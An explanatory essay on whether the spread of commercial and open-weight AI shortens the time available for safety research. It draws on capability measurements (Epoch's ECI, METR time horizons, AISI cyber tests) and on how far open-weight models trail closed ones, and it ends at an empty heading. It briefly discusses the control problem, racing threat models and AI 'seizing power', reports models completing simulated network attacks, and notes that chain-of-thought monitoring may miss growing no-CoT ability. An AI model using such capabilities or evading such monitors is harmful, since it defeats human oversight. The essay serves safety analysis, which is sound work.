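# Whether the rapid spread of commercial and open-source AI shortens the time available for safety research

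## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies spread AI models by selling access to them over the internet or by publishing them for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main website for downloadable models.

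Some people who work on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm, worry that the spread of commercial and open-source AI will bring such systems sooner and leave less time to learn how to control them. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness may speed up AI development, which would give the world less time to prepare, though he expected the effect to be modest. Judging this worry requires being precise about what developers release, what others can do with it, and what would have happened otherwise.

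### What developers release

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them using very large amounts of data. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anyone who has the weights can run the finished model without paying to train it.

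A *closed model* is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use it only through the developer's service or a licensed host. An example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone with the hardware can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares a current example, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with closed models. An *open-source model*, in the strict sense, comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Most models that people call open source do not meet this definition. Bengio and colleagues give BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, as an example of a model whose weights, data and code anyone can download, although its licence restricts some uses.

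A release helps a competitor more if it includes the training data as well as the weights. In 2024 Meta described its Llama models as open source but withheld their training data. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argued that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have built the next best thing out of Llama 2. With only the weights, an outsider can fine-tune a model, or train it a little further for a particular job. Retraining it from scratch or moving it to a different internal design also requires the original data.

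*Distillation* is a way around part of this obstacle. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, until the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so a closed model can also serve as a teacher. This is one reason the worry extends to commercial services as well as free downloads.

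The *frontier* is the highest capability that any known model has reached at a given date. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence*, which is further off, is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Safety researchers care how far off AGI and superintelligence are because of what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend.

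### Five claims

The argument runs from a release today to a shortage of safety research later, and it needs five claims to get there.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Releases bring in money, talent and attention. | Records of revenue, investment and computing power |
| 2. Published weights, papers and model outputs help others build. | Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones; technical records of how developers built their models |
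| 3. Rivals respond by moving faster. | Histories of what companies did after major releases; formal models of competition |
| 4. Advanced systems arrive earlier than they otherwise would. | Measurements of how fast the frontier moves; surveys and forecasts of arrival dates |
| 5. Safety research has less time and achieves less. | Records of safety work under competition; experiments on safety research with capable and open models |

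A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. For example, money may flow into AI but go mostly to products that use existing models. Outsiders may build a great deal on a free model without approaching the frontier of AI capability.

The argument also relies on different claims for commercial and open releases. A commercial launch would speed up AI development mostly by bringing in customers' money and attracting investors, which lets the developer buy more computing power. A free download would do so mostly by letting others copy it, and it may reduce the developer's income. Either can attract talent if it comes with published papers. Bostrom observed that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publication builds a reputation, and that a company can therefore have a selfish reason to be open.

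Earlier arrival means less safety research only if openness speeds up other AI research more than safety research. If it sped up both equally, safety researchers would have fewer years but would get as much done in them. Bostrom expected a loss because safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so further openness would speed up other AI research more than theirs. This is a reasonable guess, but it overlooks that safety researchers need models to study, and an open release may let them examine some that they otherwise could not.

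Extra effort may not make up for all of the lost time. *Serial time* is the part of the remaining time that more people cannot replace, because each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose five years remain and the spread of models removes one. A research programme whose tasks divide freely among people could make up the difference by working 25 per cent faster, since 4 × 1.25 = 5. But a programme of five experiments that each take a year and depend on the one before would complete only four.

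### Three spans of time

"The gap" or "the time left" can refer to any of three quantities. *Research time* is the calendar time left for safety research before the systems it concerns are built. *Lead time* is the time by which the leading developer is ahead of its nearest rival. *Open lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

Research time limits what anyone can learn in advance, and lead time determines whether the leader can still act on safety at the end. Bostrom imagined a case in which a developer needs six months to design, install and test a control method after the rest of the system works. A developer with an eight-month lead could stop to do this, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place to a less careful team if it stopped. A developer can restrict a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody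 can recall published weights, so the open lag is how much warning the world gets before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

These spans can change independently. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of tests, as Bengio and colleagues record. The release immediately shortened the open lag on those tests. It did not advance the frontier, because o1 had already reached that level. It also left research time unchanged, unless it led someone to build the next system sooner.

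Lead time can also nearly disappear while an open lag remains. In late November 2026, thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored the same on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, except when Fable ran at its maximum setting. A few days later, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier.

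### The history that nobody observes

Özcan and colleagues recount that within months of R1's release, OpenAI and Anthropic launched closed models that far outperformed their predecessors. This timing fits the claim that rivals respond by moving faster, but it fits equally well with the possibility that both companies would have launched the same models on the same dates anyway.

The argument depends on a *counterfactual speed-up*, meaning how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without a given release or practice. If the capability arrives on date A but would have arrived on date B without the release, the speed-up is B − A. Researchers can observe only A, so they have to estimate B from comparisons, models of competition, or records of what developers had already planned. Rapid progress shows that A came early, but better chips or unpublished research could have made B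 early too.

The size of the speed-up depends on whether the comparison is with a history missing one release or a history with no model releases at all. If only one release is missing, another developer may publish something similar a few weeks later, in which case the release brought its direct benefits forward by only those weeks. There is no such substitute if nobody releases models. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, because each addition can look acceptable while the total grows large.

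Bostrom thought that a single developer's decision to be more open would plausibly speed up progress. He could not tell whether a general rule in favour of openness would do the same, because it would help researchers share ideas but might also reduce the profits that pay for research.

### OpenAI's original plan and the objection to it

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its co-chairs Elon Musk and Sam Altman said they wanted AI to be widespread, and Altman promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. They feared that one company or person would have sole control of an enormously powerful AI. Scott Alexander objected the same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex.

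Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test and adjust his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. In a fair race Dr. Amoral wins because he skips years of testing. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes what he has so far, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. Alexander wrote that openness risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

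He explicitly assumed that AI might go from weak to superhuman very quickly and that controlling it might be hard. His argument also relied heavily on a third assumption, which he did not dwell on. He took the published ideas to be what was scarce, so that a careless person with a supercomputer would need little else.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, warned in an early email that open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous person with access to overwhelming amounts of hardware (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He still favoured sharing for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* put more weight on rivalry, arguing that OpenAI had become a credible competitor to DeepMind, Google's AI company, and that sharing its results made further competitors easier to create.

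Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing resources. He thought the public should oppose large, secret AI projects and demand openness about how AI works.

Alexander has since moved close to Hibbard's premise. In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explained that he and the other early critics had not known how much would depend on computing power, training and scale. They had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with an open model act as a frontier laboratory. Instead, people can use an open-weight model but cannot improve on it. He now calls himself neutral on open weights. He worries more about criminals using open models than about an open model seizing power, partly because he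 estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, which would leave some time to prepare.

His revision is convincing for hobbyists and small groups, who cannot pay for a frontier training run. It is less convincing for a company or government that already owns a lot of computing power, which can fine-tune the weights at scale or use the model's outputs to train another model. The revision does not affect the claims about money and rivalry, because neither depends on anyone improving a downloaded model.

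### The case for openness

Safety researchers have always been divided over openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described their disagreement and a widespread and justified fear that a few people would control the creation of AGI and the choice of its values. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, supported openness much more strongly, calling the benefits of open platforms for progress and safety "overwhelming" in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

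Outside scrutiny is one of the strongest reasons to agree with him. A university researcher who has the weights can examine a model from the inside, alter it, look for flaws and publish the results. With a closed model, the same researcher depends on the access the company grants and, as Nobel and colleagues complain, often has to trust its claims about safety. If access to weights doubled what safety researchers learn in a year, they would learn as much in four years with it as in eight without. Even with the weights, though, outsiders who lack the training data can often only guess why a flaw arose.

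*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) concludes that developers should not open-source some future models, at least at first, but it lists outside oversight, faster progress and wider control over AI as advantages of open release. Someone who expects AI to remain manageable will agree that faster progress is an advantage, but someone who expects superintelligence before a solution to the control problem will see it as a disadvantage.

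Open models may also make it less profitable to lead the AI race. Developers spend heavily on the next model partly because they expect customers to pay a high price for it, and customers have less reason to pay when a free model does nearly the same work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) reported fears that capable open models would make AI a cheap commodity and ruin frontier companies' margins. Thinner margins could leave less money for the next training run, which would delay superintelligence. But a company that can charge only while its model is better than the free ones may spend more to stay ahead, in which case open models would speed up the race.

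## Measurements of how fast the most capable models improve

Capability measurements show how fast the most capable models have improved and roughly when that pace changed, but they don't show how fast the models would have improved if AI had spread less.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. It stops distinguishing between the best models once they get nearly everything right, so no single benchmark can track their progress for long. Researchers therefore rely mostly on two broader measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and the time horizon, which ranks tasks by how long they take people.

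### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI introduced the ECI in October 2025. Each model needs scores on at least four benchmarks out of more than three dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. A plain average would not work, because different models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Instead, Epoch assigns each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The predicted score is

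1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Easy benchmarks separate weak models from each other and hard ones separate strong models. Models that have taken both kinds join the two ends of the scale together.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an arbitrary scale, which Epoch sets by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of success to failure) by the same factor. If ECI scores rise in a straight line over time, those odds therefore multiply by the same factor each year, but the abilities that models gain may not be equally useful from year to year.

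The following models each set a record when they came out. The scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | set by definition |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
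| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | set by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch later scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, at 167. The intervals for the newest models extend about three points in each direction, which is too wide to show whether Claude Fable 5 really surpassed GPT-5.5 Pro but easily narrow enough to distinguish either model from GPT-5.

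In its main finding, Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first *reasoning models* appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

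The change was less abrupt than the contrast between 14 and 6 points a year suggests. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year apart and differ by only 0.3 points. The record for non-reasoning models then rose by 8.7 points between February and December 2024, or about 11 points a year. So the average of 6 combines a nearly flat year with a fast one, and much of the acceleration had begun before anyone could buy access to a reasoning model. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, fits this pattern better. It put the change in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. But it used scores back to December 2021, and Epoch warned that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

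### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures AI progress by how long tasks take people. Its 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate.

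Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the time t that the task takes a person:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles, the model has even odds of completing tasks that take people twice as long as before.

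METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, not how long it can work alone. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are for people who are new to the project, like a freelance contractor, and an employee who knew the work would often be quicker. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, not the rate for each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

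In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task suite and re-estimated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A tenfold increase in the horizon takes about 21 months at the long-run rate (top row) but less than 10 months at the rate since 2024 (bottom row). Safety researchers who plan to finish a control method before models reach a certain level have half as long at the faster rate.

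However, the faster rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. With the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. These changes steepen the trend line even though the models are the same.

METR also found a mistake in its statistics. Until March 2026, its software penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow and inflated the 50 per cent horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent drop is about a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects a trend that spans many doublings.

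The choice of tasks matters more for individual models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but the figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. Most of the difference comes from a handful of public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. Either way, a few tasks can change a leading model's time horizon by as much as about three months of recent progress.

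By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and from that point the chart could no longer show whether the most capable models were improving faster or more slowly.

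Critics had already questioned the precision of METR's measurements. *How to game the METR plot* observed that tasks lasting one to four hours decided the results for 2025, and that there were only 14 of them. It also noted that their topics were public, so a developer could train for them without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* pointed out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously much better.

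These criticisms weaken claims about particular months more than claims about years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its best human testers, and doing so could also bias the trend. The chart provides very little evidence about whether a model release sped up progress over the next two months.

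METR published its latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that the models did much worse on tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

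### Cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar method for cybersecurity. AISI has models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and measures a model's horizon as the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time. To keep results comparable over time, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Under these conditions, AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes.

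In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends. The February estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks at the same success rate.

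The size of the latest gain is much less certain. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so these tasks can show that it is better than its predecessors but not by how much. AISI therefore could not say whether the two models were a single break from the trend or the start of a faster trend.

Its other tests show that the improvement was real. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had previously finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. These gains came from further work on an existing model, so a list of product launches would not include them.

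### A test for a capability jump

People often call a new model a jump because its score is much higher than the last one. A *capability jump* here means a gain well above what the earlier trend on the same measure predicted. Testing for one takes four steps:

1. Choose one scale and one test set-up, including the tasks, the tools and the computing budget.
2. Fit a trend using only models released before the candidate.
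3. Work out the range in which the next record should fall.
4. Check whether the candidate, with its own uncertainty, lies above that range.

Dividing the excess by the earlier yearly rate then converts it into time, which is the unit that matters for safety research.

OpenAI's o1 scored above the trend for non-reasoning models. Epoch's line for those models gives 134.3 for mid-December 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 129.0 to 139.2. o1 scored 142.7, about eight points above the line, and even the bottom of its own interval was above the range. The earlier o1-mini scored 136.6, which was still within the range, so the jump came with the second step in the series.

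This comparison is flawed because Epoch's line includes a few models that came out after o1. Fitting a line to only the eight record-setting non-reasoning models from before o1 gives about 133.4, which makes the gap slightly larger. Where the line starts matters more. o1 was about 16 months ahead of Epoch's line, which begins with GPT-4, but seven points and about seven months ahead of a line that begins with Claude 3 Opus and so leaves out the flat year. o1 was a jump on any of these lines, but the size of the jump in months is very uncertain.

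Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, show why the set-up has to stay the same. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar environments that resemble simple games, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation in September 2026, reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the same model. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison between models. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long task.

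The 37 points between those scores are therefore not a gain over time. The standard harness has only two earlier scores for comparison: 0.5 per cent for the best model in March 2026, and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July. A straight line through them reaches roughly 40 per cent by early September, well below Astra's 62.7 per cent, though percentages cannot rise in a straight line indefinitely. If the odds of success instead grow by a constant factor, the assumption used in the ECI, the projection is between 60 and 68 per cent, which includes Astra's score. Two earlier scores are too few to show which projection is right, so it is not known whether Astra's result is a jump or a continuation of the trend.

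Astra's score of 167 on the ECI was in line with the earlier trend. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for early September, with a range of 162.0 to 170.8.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures a narrow ability, what the model can do without a chain of thought, meaning without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers had previously forecast, from data up to April 2026, that the time horizon for this ability could pass 7 minutes by 2028. On the same tasks, Astra's horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Its near-perfect scores make the figure imprecise, but even the bottom of a wider range of estimates, 8 minutes, exceeds the 2028 forecast. This matters for safety research because many researchers monitor models by reading the steps they write down, which this ability doesn't require.

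A one-time jump that puts models seven months ahead shortens the time available for safety research by seven months, while a faster trend keeps shortening it every year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models showed both a one-time jump and subsequent progress two to three times as fast as before.

It is harder to tell whether the pace has increased again. METR spent several weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's own index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a one-time jump at Mythos, with no change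 in the underlying rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot verify the conclusion. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Anthropic was also partly catching up with its rivals during this period, which it could do without advancing the frontier. The public ECI data show no comparable doubling of the frontier's pace.

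### Pass-or-fail scoring and sudden abilities

A measure can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right. At 90 per cent accuracy per step, it almost never completes the task. At 99 per cent it completes the task 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it does so 90 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy per step may have improved smoothly throughout, but the ability will seem to appear suddenly to an observer who sees only passes and fails.

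*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the way researchers score answers can make abilities seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and his colleagues re-examined arithmetic by models in the GPT-3 family. The ability appeared suddenly when they gave credit only for completely correct answers, but the same outputs showed gradual improvement when they counted how many digits were wrong. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities reported on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit.

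Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of sudden abilities, replied that people often care only whether an answer is completely correct, as in arithmetic. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model became good enough at predicting text, and then rose, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. The choice of scoring rule therefore explains many sudden abilities, but not all.

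Wei's reply matters especially for safety, because a person who wants to break into a network gains little from a model that completes 31 of 32 steps and a lot from one that completes all 32. The danger therefore increases quickly, even though the underlying skill may have grown slowly. Researchers who measure accuracy on each step might be able to predict the increase.

METR's data show smooth improvement overall and sudden jumps on individual tasks. On one machine-learning task, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, passed every one. The time horizon smooths out such jumps because it combines more than 200 tasks, and models start succeeding at different tasks at different times. A smooth trend in the horizon is therefore weak evidence that any particular ability will improve gradually.

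### Evidence for slower or narrower progress

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry's claims, has argued for years that language models are too unreliable for work where mistakes matter. A 50 per cent horizon is a generous standard. If a model had a constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute of work, a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent would be about 10 minutes at 99 per cent. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

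This objection concerns the level of capability, but the time available for research also depends on how fast capability grows. On METR's tasks, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates. If a model's error rate is constant throughout a task, halving that rate doubles its horizon at any chosen success rate. Reliability could therefore be poor today and still be improving as fast as the headline figures.

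In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the growth rate too. He compared benchmark results with data on how AI performs on real research tasks inside AI companies. He estimates that, at 80 per cent success, OpenAI's models can handle tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's can handle tasks of about 9 minutes. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark using ECI scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those estimates predicted.

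Naam is right that benchmark horizons do not describe ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, while real research often has neither. His case for slow growth is less convincing, because it depends heavily on the 80 per cent threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they improved from 13 to 35 per cent. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

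Both findings can be true if the models are quickly becoming able to do long tasks occasionally but remain unreliable at short ones. The results also vary by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. As ixbt.com notes, OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which makes any trend in these data harder to interpret.

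Epoch's April 2026 report offers further evidence that the acceleration is uneven. Epoch compared eight possible growth curves on four measures, testing how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Epoch cautioned that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

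The acceleration may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part. The ECI had shown no slowdown by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above Epoch's line.

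### Why the date of a change cannot identify its cause

The clearest change in pace coincides with both a new training method and a commercial release, OpenAI's launch of the first reasoning models in September 2024. This overlap is nearly unavoidable because outsiders usually cannot test a model until its developer releases it. The effect of a new method therefore normally becomes public at a product launch, and the measurements do not show when the earlier research took place.

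Even the date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 on the ECI and in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. If the change began in April, it came too early for Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, released on 18 April 2024, to have helped anyone train a better model. Llama 3 itself scored about five points below the best closed model of that month. If the change began in October, the release had time to contribute, but so did many other developments.

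The ECI data don't establish whether DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model that attracted enormous attention in January 2025, sped up the frontier. The index did not visibly start rising faster after R1's release. GPT-5, released that August, was within a tenth of a point of the straight line that Epoch fits to all record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 onwards. But only two of the models on that line came out before R1, which is too few to establish how fast the frontier was moving without it. Progress might also have slowed if R1 had not frightened DeepSeek's competitors into working harder.

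The unevenness of the gains is better evidence of their cause than their timing is. Progress sped up most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. It sped up less, or not at all, on WeirdML, and models remain weak on tasks that require judgement. A general influx of money and talent would probably have produced more even improvement, which suggests that the immediate cause was the new training methods. The spread of AI may still have contributed, because developers had to pay for that training, and some of the money may have come from customers and investors attracted by earlier releases.

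## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best model at any date is almost always closed, so measurements of the frontier don't show how soon everyone else gets the same abilities. That delay is relevant to the claim that published weights, papers and model outputs help others build models. Estimates of the open-weight lag since late 2025 range from about two months to ten. They differ mostly because researchers use different tests and different criteria for deciding that one model has matched another.

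### Epoch's two estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models over the period since January 2023, using its combined benchmark score, the ECI. Open-weight models took an average of 3.5 months to match the highest score of any model, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch's headline gave the lag as about three months. On the same day, the best open-weight model scored an average of 7 points below the best model overall, with an interval of 0 to 14.

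The lag varied widely within the periods these averages cover. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so there was no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison in May 2026 and found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. This is weak evidence that they are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the interval around the earlier estimate and Epoch had changed its method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch now takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

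### How eight points can equal four months

Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. By Epoch's figures, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. A four-month lag therefore looks too short, and two features of the method explain why.

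The measured lag depends partly on the date from which Epoch starts counting. Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 in Epoch's May data, which differ slightly from the September scores given earlier. That was above GPT-5, at 150.0, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5. GPT-5 held the record until Gemini 3 Pro appeared on 18 November 2025, so Epoch counts from 17 November and gets a lag of about five months. Counting from GPT-5's release would give a lag of more than eight months.

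The measured lag also depends on how close a match has to be. Epoch creates many random variations of its benchmark data, called bootstrap samples, and recalculates the index for each. An open-weight model counts as caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of the samples, so a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. If Kimi K2.6 passes this test against GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, its lag on the day of release falls from five months to two and a half. When Epoch instead requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag across models rises from four months to six.

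For most purposes, six months is the better estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The four-month figure measures how long it takes an open-weight model to stop being clearly worse, and people usually mean more than that by catching up.

The gap in points can also change while the gap in months stays the same, if the frontier speeds up or slows down. A six-month lag amounts to 3 points if the frontier rises by 6 points a year and to 7 points if it rises by 14. A growing gap in points may therefore mean only that closed models and open ones are both improving faster, with the open ones still the same number of months behind.

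### Cybersecurity

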